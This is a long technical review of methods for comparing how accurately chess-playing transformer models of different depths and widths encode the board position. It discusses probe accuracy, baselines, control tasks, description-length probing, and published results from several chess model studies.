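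Overfitting on this scale is unlikely in Karvonen's models. The Atari models had about 300,000 tokens of play for at least 6 million parameters, whereas his larger chess model had about 130 characters of unique training text per parameter. The risk grows if the model is enlarged without adding games, since a 16 × 1024 model would have only 32 characters per parameter. It is greater still for models like the one Toshniwal and colleagues trained on 200,000 games. That model has 12 layers of width 768 and about 85 million parameters, more than either of Karvonen's, and it had one-eightieth as many games. Kim measured prediction error, so the study doesn't show that an overfitted chess model would also encode the board badly.

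The remaining difficulty is chance, since two training runs of the same shape can end up with different methods. If s is the typical spread in accuracy between runs of one shape, the difference between the averages of two shapes, with r runs of each, has a random error of about s√(2/r). This is 1.4s with one run each, 0.63s with five and 0.5s with eight. It's also impossible to estimate s from one run of each shape. Testing the probe on more games doesn't reduce this error, because it only measures the same networks more precisely.

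### Changing one dimension at a time

The simplest design varies depth or width and holds the other fixed. In the table, the four models of width 512 form a depth series and the three with 16 layers form a width series. In practical terms, each series shows how much the board encoding improves when layers are added or widened, including the effects of everything else that changes as a result. A series is much more informative than a pair of models because it can show whether the gain from depth levels off, as it should if the model traces pieces by doubling.

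A series of models that varies only in depth can't separate the effect of depth from that of the number of parameters, N, but comparing it with a series that varies in width can give a hint. If only N mattered, all six models would lie on one curve of accuracy against N. If depth helped beyond adding parameters, the 24 × 512 and 36 × 512 models would lie above the curve through the 16-layer models.

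### Equal parameters

Equal-parameter comparisons test how best to divide a fixed number of parameters between depth and width. *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) is an early and careful example. It tests whether depth helps language models understand new combinations of familiar parts, such as a sentence with "hedgehog" as its object when the word appeared only as a subject in training. Earlier evidence for depth was hard to interpret because the deeper models were also larger.

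Petty and colleagues built three families of models with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. Within a family, deeper models had narrower MLPs in every layer, which kept the total number of parameters constant. They trained all the models on the same amount of web text, about 131 billion tokens, and then on four tasks that tested new combinations. They ran the main comparisons five times.

Deeper models generally did better, but most of the benefit came from the first few layers. On three of the tasks, accuracy levelled off between 2 and 6 layers in every family. On general text prediction, the best depth grew with the budget, from 5 layers in the smallest family to 12 and then 24. Beyond the best depth, performance slowly got worse as the MLPs became narrower than the residual stream. Comparing one deep, narrow model with one shallow, wide model can therefore favor either depth or width,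 depending on which side of the best depth the two models fall.

Depth also helped unevenly. In both versions of a task where models turn sentences into logical formulas, depth helped with familiar words in new roles, but even the deepest models failed at new sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training. An average over both kinds of test would have hidden this difference, and per-square accuracy in chess can hide differences in the same way.

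Petty and colleagues changed only the MLPs and kept the residual stream's width constant. This would suit a probing study well, because the probe would have the same number of inputs on every model. An 8-layer chess model of width 512 normally has MLPs of width 2,048. Widening them to 5,120 would give the model 50,331,648 parameters, exactly as many as the 16 × 512 model, with the same heads in each layer and a probe of the same size. If the 16-layer model still encoded the board better, neither parameter count nor probe size could explain the gain. Comparing the 36 × 512 and 16 × 768 models can't rule out probe size as an explanation, because the wider model's probe has 50% more weights.

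Studies that compare models with equal parameter counts disagree about how much shape matters. Kaplan and colleagues found that it made little difference: a 6-layer model of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of width 1,600. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 152 shapes at sizes close to those of chess models, from 0.3 to 50 million parameters. The best depth was 6 layers at the smallest size, 32 at 30 million parameters and 40 at 50 million. By that standard, Karvonen's models are very shallow for their size. The exact depths may not carry over to chess, because the models Sun and colleagues tested read English text one byte at a time and had unusually small attention heads. Sun and colleagues also caution that they matched models by parameter count but not by computation or depth-specific tuning.

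Evidence from larger models is mixed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, gave their 1.9-billion-parameter model 36 layers after finding that a moderate increase in depth improved its benchmark results at a fixed parameter count. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) reports the opposite at about 7 billion parameters. A model with 32 layers of width 4,096 reached a lower test loss (2.298) than one with 64 layers of width 2,896 (2.417). The paper concludes that the deeper model's extra parameters were not learning. The cause could be the model's shape or training settings that suited the wider model better, and these two losses aren't enough to tell which.

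Dey and colleagues' results give some support to the second possibility. When they repeated the comparison of shapes with CompleteP, models only about 10 times as wide as they were deep came close to the best loss for their computation. At 1.5 billion parameters, CompleteP needed 12% less computation than μP for the best shape and 34% less for a model with 179 layers, so the deepest model gained the most from better settings. The 36 × 512 chess model is about 14 times as wide as it is deep, and the 16 × 768 model is 48 times as wide. If the results on text carry over to chess, the two should predict moves about equally well when properly tuned. A clear difference in how well they encode the board would then be hard to explain by one model being better overall.

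### Equal computation

An equal-compute comparison tests which shape gives the best result for a fixed amount of training computation. Karvonen's 8-layer model does half as many operations per token as the 16-layer one, so it would need 1.2 million steps to use the same total. If it caught up, the larger model's advantage at 600,000 steps would have come from extra computation, which a smaller model could also use. However, the longer run would repeat the same games about 19 times, and the model may learn less from later repeats than from new games. Using fresh games from the Lichess database would avoid the repetition, but the two models would then train on different data.

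The correction is small for the 36 × 512 and 16 × 768 pair, since 630,000 steps for the wide model would take as much computation as 600,000 for the deep one. Models trained with the same number of operations can still take different amounts of time to train. Each layer has to wait for the one before it, and Petty and colleagues found that the time per training step grew linearly with depth even though the number of parameters stayed constant. A shallow model can therefore train on more data in the same number of hours. Even when two models are trained with equal computation, the smaller one does fewer operations each time it predicts a character.

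### Equal loss

A larger chess model usually predicts moves better, and better prediction may go along with a better encoding of the board. Comparing models at equal loss tests whether size makes a difference beyond that. Petty and colleagues took a shallow model's final loss as the target and, for each deeper model, chose the saved version that had reached the same loss. They then trained these versions to turn sentences into formulas. Deeper models still generalised better, up to about six layers. The same held when the researchers matched the models' loss on familiar examples of the task. Both checks used a single run per model, so they are weaker evidence than the main comparison.

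The chess version would compare the finished 8-layer model with an earlier checkpoint of the 16-layer model that predicts the next character equally well. If the deeper model represented the board more accurately, depth would seem to favour tracking the position over other ways of predicting moves. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because a deeper model may predict better by tracking the board better, and matching the losses would then remove the effect being tested.

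Two models with equal loss can also have different abilities. The loss averages over every character, and in PGN many of these are move numbers and spaces that a model can predict without knowing where the pieces are. One model might reach the target loss by memorizing openings and another by tracking the pieces into the endgame. Matching the loss separately for characters that name a piece or a destination, and for early and late moves, would give a closer comparison. The saved version of the larger model also differs because it comes from the middle of a run, before the learning rate has fallen to its final value. Retraining the larger model on a shorter schedule that ends at the target loss would remove that difference.

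## What a probe score means

Each of these designs compares probe scores, usually per-square accuracy. The best probe labels 99.1% of squares correctly on Karvonen's 8-layer model and 99.6% on his 16-layer model, a gap of half a percentage point. Most squares are easy to label, so even a large difference in how well two models track the pieces may change the score only slightly.

### From squares to boards

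The probe mislabels 0.9% of squares on the 8-layer model and 0.4% on the 16-layer one, an average of 0.58 and 0.26 wrong squares per 64-square board. The 8-layer error rate is about 2.25 times as high, but the published scores have only one decimal place, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 2.7.

A single wrong square can change which moves are legal, so exact-board accuracy is often the more useful measure. If errors on different squares were independent, the chance of labelling a whole board correctly would be

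0.991⁶⁴ ≈ 56% for the 8-layer model

0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 77% for the 16-layer model

and half a point per square would become 21 points per board.

Errors on different squares aren't independent, though, because one misplaced piece usually causes errors on two squares. In the "Rd1" example, White has rooks on a1 and f1. If the f1 rook moved but the network encodes the move as the a1 rook's, the probe gets d1 right but wrongly labels a1 as empty and f1 as holding a rook. If every misplaced piece caused two errors and misplacements were independent of each other, boards would average 0.29 and 0.13 misplaced pieces, and about 75% and 88% of boards would be entirely correct. The table also shows the two extremes that the same per-square scores allow.

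| How the errors fall | Exact boards at 99.1% per square | Exact boards at 99.6% per square |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than one wrong square on a board | 42% | 74% |
| Independently on each square | 56% | 77% |
| In independent pairs | 75% | 88% |
| All on a few boards with every square wrong | 99.1% | 99.6% |

The two ranges overlap, so the per-square scores alone don't prove that the deeper model gets more whole boards right. Researchers can settle this by counting the boards with no errors, which takes no new data because the probe has already labelled every square.

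### What simple guesses get right

A probe can score well even on a network that has learned nothing. Karvonen also fitted probes to networks with random weights, and these probes labelled 75.0% of squares correctly when the network had 8 layers and 74.7% when it had 16.

Simple guesses can get much of a chess board right. Half the squares are empty at the start and each capture empties another, so guessing that every square is empty is right for at least 50% of squares. Early in the game, it's better to guess that nothing has moved. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3, six squares have changed, so the starting position is still right for the other 58, or 91%. A majority-class baseline guesses each square's most common contents across the training games, and fitting it separately for each move number makes it more accurate. A probe on an untrained network can probably do something similar, because random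 layers still preserve some information about their input, such as the transcript's length.

Per-square accuracy also gives a queen no more weight than an empty square. A probe that never recognised either side's queen would normally mislabel at most two of the 64 squares, so it could still score 96.9%. The F1 score avoids this because it is calculated separately for each type of piece. For queens, precision P is the share of squares labelled "queen" that hold one, and recall R is the share of queens that the probe finds. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so a probe that never finds a queen scores 0 for queens.

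On Karvonen's untrained networks, F1 was about 0.82 for empty squares but only 0.47 to 0.68 for pieces. On the trained networks, nearly every score was 0.98 or higher. The deeper model did better on nine of the 13 labels, equally well on one and slightly worse on three, including both kings. Its biggest gains were on the opponent's pawns (from 0.980 to 0.997) and rooks (from 0.973 to 0.987). PGN may explain the king scores, because each side has only one king and its last recorded move gives its square, however often it has moved. But the deficits are only 0.001 to 0.003, too small to interpret with one training run per depth.

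Another remedy is masking, which leaves the easy squares out of the score. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) ignored empty squares when they scored boards. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a long list. They kept the features that indicated a particular piece on a particular square with at least 95% precision. The boards reconstructed from these features had an F1 of 0.85 on the trained 8-layer chess model and 0.01 on a version with random weights. Masking explains only part of that low baseline, because linear probes on untrained networks still score around 0.5 or 0.6 on pieces. The 95% rule must also have removed many informed guesses.

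Researchers can also mask squares that still have their starting contents. If 40 of the 64 squares are unchanged and the probe gets them all right, the errors all fall on the other 24, and scores of 99.1% and 99.6% become 97.6% and 98.9%. But masking also hides some real mistakes. In the "Rd1" example, a1 still holds its original rook, so the mask would remove the error there and keep only the one on f1. It therefore makes sense to report both the masked and full scores.

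### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Masking treats each square as either easy or hard. Garg proposes a more general method, in which researchers first state which simple inputs they consider easy and then measure how much those inputs predict. For labels such as the contents of a square, the normalised score is

U = (A − F) / (C − F)

A is the probe's accuracy. F is the floor, the best accuracy possible from the simple inputs alone, and C is the ceiling, the best accuracy possible from the full input. U is the share of the headroom, C − F, that the probe recovers. For numerical targets, Garg replaces accuracy with R², the share of the target's variance that a prediction explains. For a target T and simple inputs O, the floor is then 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T), and the ceiling is the same formula with the full input in place of O.

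In Othello and chess the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The formula then simplifies to

U = 1 − (1 − A) / (1 − F)

which is the share of the floor's errors that the probe avoids. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses the same expression, called probe error reduction, but compares the probe with one trained on randomly shuffled targets.

Garg tested the method on Othello-GPT with 1,000 random games and three sets of simple inputs, each including the previous one. None of the inputs involves working out which discs flip.

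| Simple inputs | Floor, black/white/empty | Share recovered by linear probe (0.745) | Floor, mine/yours/empty | Share recovered by linear probe (0.986) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 33% | 0.62 | 96% |
| Also whether one of the last four moves was there | 0.66 | 24% | 0.66 | 96% |
| Also who placed a disc there, and when | 0.80 | −30% | 0.81 | 92% |

The last set of inputs describes the board as it would look if discs never flipped, so all the headroom above its floor comes from flips. The linear black/white probe scores below this floor, so disc placement alone can account for its score. The mine/yours probe recovers 92% of the headroom, so its accuracy depends on information about the flips. Empty squares also raise the floors, since the third set of inputs gets only about 65% of occupied squares right.

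A probe can score below the floor if the network has discarded some of the simple inputs or holds them in a form the probe cannot read. The activations could still contain something new, so Garg also fitted probes on the placement inputs and the activations together. With black/white labels, adding the activations changed accuracy by −0.001, which confirms that a linear probe gains nothing from them when the labels are absolute colours. With mine/yours labels, adding them raised accuracy by 0.180.

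For chess, the share of headroom a model recovers depends heavily on the choice of floor. With the random-weights scores as floors, Karvonen's models recover 96.4% and 98.4%. But simple inputs may predict far more than 75% of squares, because PGN moves give the piece type and destination. With a hypothetical floor of 98%, the same two models would recover 55% and 80%. A floor fitted on PGN doesn't apply to UCI, which leaves out the piece type.

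Researchers have to fit a new floor for each data set, even when the notation stays the same. Garg tested scGPT, a model of gene activity, on two sets of measurements where simple inputs alone gave floors of 0.60 and 0.13 in R². The probe's raw scores were 0.81 and 0.57, but it recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%. In chess, games between people repeat familiar openings more than random legal games do, so the same guesses will work better on the human games.

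The random-weights baseline depends on the network as well as the data, so each model size needs its own. A wider untrained network gives the probe more random combinations of the input to use. The layer can matter too. When Karvonen used probes to sort players by skill, the scores on untrained networks rose in deeper layers, which he could not explain. A fair baseline therefore uses the same depth, width and layer as the trained model.

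### How much of the work the probe does

A probe learns from labelled examples, and with enough weights it can memorise many of them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this memorisation in probes trained on the activations of ELMo, an older recurrent language model. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label.

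Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so its extra 0.1 points on the real task may just reflect a greater ability to memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe relied on spurious features. The network may still have the property.

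Selectivity and accuracy can rank two representations in opposite orders. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), a gap about as large as the one between Karvonen's models. But its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, and that the probe uses this as a shortcut to predict their parts of speech.

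*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to sequences in a way that would suit chess. One control gives every state at the same position the same random label, which in chess would mean assigning a random board to each move number. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so the activations at White's twentieth move would be paired with the board from another game at the same move. If a wider model's score rose by the same amount on the real boards and on these controls, its probe's extra capacity could explain the gain.

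A high control score can also come from the network itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reads properties by prompting a language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels and ranked worst of the probes by selectivity, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that randomly chosen labels must be unrelated to what the network encodes. A probe can easily learn each word's random label if the activations make the word easy to identify.

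*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In its setup, two people have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, sending the label for one chess square, which has 13 possible values, takes log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits, and sending the labels for all 64 squares takes about 237 bits.

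In the online version of the method, the sender transmits a small first block of labels at full price. Both people then fit the same probe to that block, and the sender uses its predictions to shorten the next one. They refit the probe on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until the data run out. The total length is

t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels and pᵢ is the probability assigned by the probe fitted on the first i blocks. Labels that the probe predicts confidently and correctly cost almost nothing, so the code is short if the probe learns from few examples. Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which counts the cost of the probe's weights directly, and the two versions agreed.

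Code length was more informative than accuracy in experiments on ELMo. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the code length was 302 kilobits for the random labels and only 173 for the real ones. In another experiment, probes on trained and partly randomised versions of ELMo scored 97.8% and 95.7%, with code lengths of 192 and 294 kilobits. For chess models of different widths, code length should reduce the advantage of a larger probe, because extra weights usually need more examples to fit. It also uses the probabilities that the probe assigns, so it can still distinguish two models whose probes both get nearly every square right.

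Projecting the activations to a common dimension removes the difference in probe size. The usual method is principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the activations vary most. Garg used it to compress scGPT's activations to 64 numbers and chose the directions from the training data alone, so the test data could not influence them. However, this method can discard information about the board that lies in directions where the activations vary little. A random projection treats all directions equally, but it makes them overlap more and so removes one of the real advantages of a wide model.

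A probe of limited rank receives the whole vector but can use only a fixed number of weighted sums, which it learns during training, so the directions don't have to be chosen in advance. With a limit of 10, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe lost just 0.2 points on the real task, while its control score fell from 71.2% to 64.0%. A chess version could set one limit for all 64 squares and plot accuracy against that limit to show how many dimensions each model needs to encode the board.

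### More information, or a more linear form

If a deeper model still scores higher after all these checks, its activations may contain more information about the board, or the same information in a form that a linear probe can decode more easily.

The transcript determines the board position, so the input always contains the information needed to reconstruct it. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on the transcript can add information about the board. But the probe reads the vector at a single token, so attention has to gather the information there first. A low score can therefore mean that the network hasn't yet gathered the necessary moves, that it has gathered them but hasn't computed the position, or that it has computed the position but stored it nonlinearly.

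In Othello, the choice of labels can greatly affect a linear probe's score. With black/white labels, Garg's linear probe scored 0.745 and a nonlinear one scored 0.892, so a good deal of the information was present but not linearly readable. With mine/yours labels, the two scored 0.986 and 0.985, so the nonlinear probe had no advantage.

The same comparison would help with Karvonen's models. If a small nonlinear probe also scored about half a point higher on the 16-layer model, the deeper model would probably have more information about the board at that token. If the gap disappeared, the two models might hold the same information in different forms. Or the nonlinear probe might have completed a calculation that the 8-layer model had left unfinished, such as working out which rook moved, and a stronger probe would be more likely to do this.

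Linear readability is worth measuring in its own right when comparing model sizes. Each layer starts by computing weighted sums of the residual stream, so it can use a linear encoding of the board immediately but would need extra computation to decode a nonlinear one. Testing whether models actually use the encoding requires interventions.

### Counting games and training runs

Errors also cluster within games. If a network's representation of a rook is wrong at move 20, the same error can recur in every position until the rook moves again. Counting each square as a separate observation therefore makes a score look more precise than it is.

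Garg dealt with this by drawing whole test games at random, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the accuracy many times to see how much it varied. For the linear mine/yours probe, the 95% interval from 200 test games was 0.981 to 0.990, or 0.9 percentage points wide. If the roughly 100,000 labelled squares had been independent, the interval would have been only about 0.14 percentage points wide.

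An interval of 0.9 points is wider than the gap between Karvonen's models, but he tested on 10,000 games, 50 times as many. If errors cluster about as strongly in chess as in Othello, his interval would be narrower by a factor of √50, making it about 0.13 points. The choice of test games is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

The probe's random starting weights can also affect its score. Voita and Titov found that with one seed (the number that sets the random choices), ELMo's first layer scored 97.48% and its second 97.31%, while with another seed they scored 97.38% and 97.48%. The higher-scoring layer changed although ELMo was the same. The code lengths were stable across five seeds and clearly distinguished the layers.

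The probe score also depends on the seed used to train the model. Garg trained small transformers of five sizes to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, with five runs of each size. Between the second-smallest size and the largest, the number of parameters grew 31-fold and the probe's average R² rose from 0.60 to 0.64. Runs of the same size typically differed from their average by 0.04 or 0.05, so if only one run of each size had been compared, the smaller model would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of scoring higher. On data unlike the training data, the average rose from 0.29 to 0.40 and the spread was only 0.02 to 0.03, so the larger model would almost certainly have scored higher even with one run of each.

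## Chess models trained at different depths and widths

Only a few experiments have compared how well chess language models of different sizes encode the board. Karvonen's comparison of two models is the most direct, because he fitted the same kind of probe to both and published each probe's accuracy.

### Eight layers and sixteen

Karvonen changed only the number of layers and kept the width, the games and the training settings the same. The table shows the two models' results.

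| | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Squares labelled correctly by the best probe | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| The same, with random weights | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Players' skill, best probe | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| The same, with random weights | 70.2% | 69.3% |
| Legal moves | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Score against Stockfish level 0 | 46% | 64% |

The deeper model's advantage comes from training. Extra layers alone don't make the board easier to read, since the 16-layer network scores slightly lower than the 8-layer one when both have random weights.

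The skill probe classified players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength in chess, as below 1550 or above 2050. The deeper model reduced probe errors by about a sixth on this task and by more than half in tracking the pieces on the board. A few dozen moves don't determine a player's rating, so even a perfect reader of the transcript would misclassify some unknown share of players. The two reductions therefore aren't directly comparable, and they don't show whether extra layers help more with tracking pieces than with judging skill.

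The deeper model also makes about half as many illegal moves. Both legal-move rates are so close to 100% that rounding affects this comparison, and the shallower model could make anywhere from 1.4 to 3 times as many illegal moves as the deeper one. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one illegal move in 40 would fall from about 15% to 8%. On another 5,000 positions, with five moves sampled from each model per position, the legal-move rates were 99.8% and 99.9%.

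Stockfish is one of the strongest chess programs, and level 0 is its weakest setting, at roughly 1300 Elo. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. Karvonen stopped each game at turn 90, because the models can't process longer transcripts, and gave the win to any side that was ahead by more than a pawn in Stockfish's evaluation. He later ran 5,000 games per model with a different limit on Stockfish's search, and the scores were 49.6% and 69.6%. The gap of about 20 points is much too large to be due to luck in individual games. However, both matches used the same two networks, so we can't tell from them how much another pair would differ.

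Training the larger model took 152 GPU hours, compared with 72 for the smaller one, and Karvonen reports one training run for each depth. His results show that the larger model encodes the board more accurately, but they don't separate the effect of the extra layers from the effect of the added parameters and computation.

### Where the board appears

The 8-layer model's board is most accurate at layer 6. The 16-layer model needs 12 layers to reach comparable accuracy, though it ends up with a more accurate board. Karvonen notes that it might seem most efficient for the deeper network to have learned the same first six layers as the shallower one and kept the other ten for choosing a move.

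Perhaps training doesn't favor computing the board early. The loss depends only on the last layer's prediction, so a board computed by layer 12 is as useful as one computed by layer 6 if the remaining layers are enough to choose a move. Training adjusts all the layers together and may spread this computation across them, with each layer doing a smaller part. If so, the peak should stay about three-quarters of the way through deeper models, near layer 18 of 24 or layer 27 of 36.

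Or the deeper network may use its extra layers for work that the shallower one doesn't do. Resolving ambiguous PGN moves such as "Rd1", which doesn't identify the rook that moved, is a more likely reason than tracing pieces back through long chains of moves. More layers would let the network make more decisions about which piece moved, each building on earlier ones, whereas tracing takes few layers if the network doubles the number of moves it covers with each layer.

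The two explanations can be tested on easy squares, such as those that have kept their original pieces. If the network spreads all its work evenly across its layers, even these squares should become readable late in the deeper model. If it needs the extra layers only for difficult cases, the easy squares should be readable by about layer 6 in both models, and only the difficult ones should take until layer 12. Karvonen's accuracies average over all squares and all moves, so they can't distinguish the two explanations. Plotting accuracy by layer separately for each type of square would, without training any new models.

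The layer profiles also show that comparing models of different depths at the last layer would be misleading, because the board is harder to read there than at earlier layers. Skill, by contrast, is easiest to read at the last layer, and Karvonen suggests that the final layers combine the board, a range of possible moves and the skill estimate to pick a move. The board is easiest to read two layers before the last in the 8-layer model and four layers before the last in the 16-layer model, so last-layer scores would partly measure how much of the board each network has overwritten. Balogh and Jelasity read the board only from the last layer, so their accuracies may understate what their models encode earlier on, and by different amounts at different depths.

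### Stronger play when the board is given

The deeper model's better results against Stockfish don't necessarily mean that it tracks the board better. A model that loses track of a bishop will probably play badly, but choosing a good move also requires judging positions, and a larger model may do that better even if it tracks the pieces no more accurately.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained models that receive each position as a FEN string, a line of text that gives the contents of all 64 squares, the side to move, and the castling and *en passant* rights. The models therefore don't have to track the board from move to move. Their data set, ChessBench, contains 10 million Lichess games, with Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The models learn to predict these estimates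 and then play the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

The three chess models differ in width and depth. The smallest has 8 layers of width 256 and 9 million parameters. It reached 2025 Elo in a tournament among chess programs and solved 88.9% of 10,000 chess puzzles. The second model also has 8 layers, but its width is 1,024 and it has 136 million parameters. It reached 2259 Elo and solved 94.5% of the puzzles. The largest has 16 layers of width 1,024 and 270 million parameters, and it reached 2299 Elo and solved 95.4% of the puzzles. All three models received the exact board position as input, so better tracking of the board can't explain the improvement.

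Adding width made a much bigger difference than adding depth, but the wider model also had 15 times as many parameters as the smallest one, while the 16-layer model had only twice as many as the 8-layer model. Going from 8 to 16 layers raised the rating by 40 points, with a reported margin of error of about 15 points on each rating.

Ruoss and colleagues also varied depth while adjusting the width of the residual stream and the MLPs to keep the number of parameters fixed. These models were about as large as the smallest one and trained on 1 million games. They solved 54.7% of 1,000 puzzles with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. The differences among the last three are small enough to be chance, so using more than 8 layers added little. The drop from 2 to 4 layers is too large for the choice of puzzles to explain, which suggests that at least one of those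 two models trained badly or had an unsuitable shape.

Depth can therefore improve chess play even when the number of parameters is fixed and the model is given the board position as input. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that a deeper network may be able to look further ahead by performing more search steps across its layers. The same could be true of Karvonen's 16-layer model. Its extra layers might improve its choice of moves, its record of the board, or both, any of which would raise its score against Stockfish.

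The rate of legal moves is closer to a test of tracking, but a model can represent every piece's position correctly and still make an illegal move. Ruoss and colleagues trained a version that picks a move directly instead of estimating winning chances. It received the full board as input and chose a legal move in 99.5% of 1,000 test positions. Its error rate was about the same as that of Karvonen's models, which had to infer the board. The models and test positions differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show that when over 99% of moves are legal, an illegal move doesn't necessarily mean that the model has misplaced a piece.

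### More layers, with few games and with many

Toshniwal and colleagues compared three model sizes without fitting a probe. They gave each model the starting square of a move and checked whether the destination it predicted was legal. The smallest model had 12 layers of width 768 and about 85 million parameters. The next had the same width but 16 layers, for about 113 million parameters. The largest was both deeper and wider, with 24 layers of width 1,024 and about 302 million parameters.

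Each model was trained on 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 games and tested on 1,000 positions. One version of the test gave the model the starting square of the piece the player moved next. The other gave it the square of a different piece, chosen at random from those that could legally move. The table shows the share of predicted destinations that were legal.

| Training games | Piece tested | 12 × 768 | 16 × 768 | 24 × 1024 |
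|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | The one that moved next | 74.0% | 72.3% | 67.8% |
| 15,000 | Another one | 65.5% | 64.5% | 62.5% |
| 50,000 | The one that moved next | 92.9% | 92.9% | 93.7% |
| 50,000 | Another one | 85.8% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| 200,000 | The one that moved next | 97.7% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| 200,000 | Another one | 91.9% | 94.7% | 94.6% |

When models were trained on 200,000 games, size made almost no difference to results on the piece that moved next. Going from 12 to 16 layers changed the result by two positions out of 1,000. On the other pieces, the same step improved the result by 28 positions, about 2.5 times the standard error for two independent samples. The largest model, with 2.7 times as many parameters as the 16-layer one, did no better on this test.

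Moving a randomly chosen piece is probably the harder of the two tests. Players tend to move a piece that has something useful to do, and a model can often predict where it will go from similar games. A random piece may have no sensible move, so the model depends more on the rules and the position. The gain on this test from four extra layers is therefore some evidence that depth helps a model track the board, although the parameter count also rose by a third.

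The 12-layer model failed in 81 positions on this test. In 49 of them, its move left its own king in check, and in 26 another piece blocked the way. Only four of its moves were impossible for the type of piece on the starting square, so most of the errors don't come from losing track of what stands there. A blocked move may mean that the model has misplaced the blocking piece, or that it hasn't fully learned that bishops, rooks and queens can't jump. Toshniwal and colleagues didn't break down the 16-layer model's errors in this way, so its improvement could come from handling checks better.

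Toshniwal and colleagues also tested more directly whether a model tracks where the pieces are. They trained some models on games in which a random 15% of the moves began with the letter of the piece that moved. They could then give a model an ordinary game followed by "N" and check whether the next square it predicted held a knight that could move. The 12-layer model was right in every position when the letter matched the piece that moved next in the game, and in 99.6% when it stood for another type of piece. This left larger models almost no room to improve, and the three sizes were compared only on predicting the square a piece moves to.

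The amount of training data made a much larger difference than model size. When the number of games rose from 15,000 to 200,000, the 12-layer model's rate of legal destinations rose from 74.0% to 97.7%, and the number of moves that were impossible for the piece fell from 168 to 1 per 1,000. With only 15,000 games, the largest model did worst on both tests. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and note that tuning settings such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, might have helped the larger models.

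Ruoss and colleagues also saw overfitting, in models that received the board position as input. Models with 7 million or more parameters began to overfit when trained on 10,000 games, but not when trained on 100,000. A large model that does poorly after training on few games may therefore be overfitting rather than failing to track the pieces.

### A public grid of seven shapes

Neither Karvonen's comparison nor the one by Toshniwal and colleagues includes models that differ only in width. A larger set of models would allow that comparison and several others. jd0g's *chess-gpt*, released on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, contains chess models in seven shapes, including all six in the earlier table of parameter counts. They were trained on games that Karvonen had published, in which Stockfish plays White at about 3200 Elo against versions of itself rated from 1300 to 3200.

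The *ChessGPT-2* model card lists each model's loss on games held out from training (lower is better). The last column below shows which layers have published board probes, and is taken from a separate card, *ChessGPT Board Probes*.

| Layers × width | Parameters (millions) | Validation loss | Layers with board probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 512 | 25.7 | 0.2944 | None |
| 16 × 512 | 50.9 | 0.2725 | All 16 |
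| 24 × 512 | 76.1 | 0.2628 | All 24 |
| 36 × 512 | 113.8 | 0.2583 | First 24 |
| 12 × 768 | 85.8 | 0.2652 | None |
| 16 × 768 | 114.1 | 0.2608 | All 16 |
| 16 × 1024 | 202.5 | 0.2578 | All 16 |

Increasing depth or width lowered the models' loss on move prediction, but by less with each increase. At a width of 512, going from 8 to 16 layers lowered the loss by 0.0219, going from 16 to 24 lowered it by 0.0097, and going from 24 to 36 lowered it by 0.0045. At 16 layers, going from a width of 512 to 768 lowered the loss by 0.0117, and going from 768 to 1,024 lowered it by 0.0030.

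The loss does not always fall as the number of parameters rises. The 24 × 512 model has a lower loss than the 12 × 768 model despite having 10 million fewer parameters. In the equal-parameter pair, the 36 × 512 model reaches 0.2583 and the 16 × 768 model 0.2608. The 36 × 512 model also comes within 0.0005 of the 16 × 1024 model's loss with 56% of the parameters. All three comparisons favour depth, but the card lists only one loss per shape, so there is no way to tell how much of a difference as small as 0.0025 is due to chance. Training settings could also matter. The card lists them only for the widest model, which used the same maximum learning rate as Karvonen's, and that rate may suit some shapes better than others.

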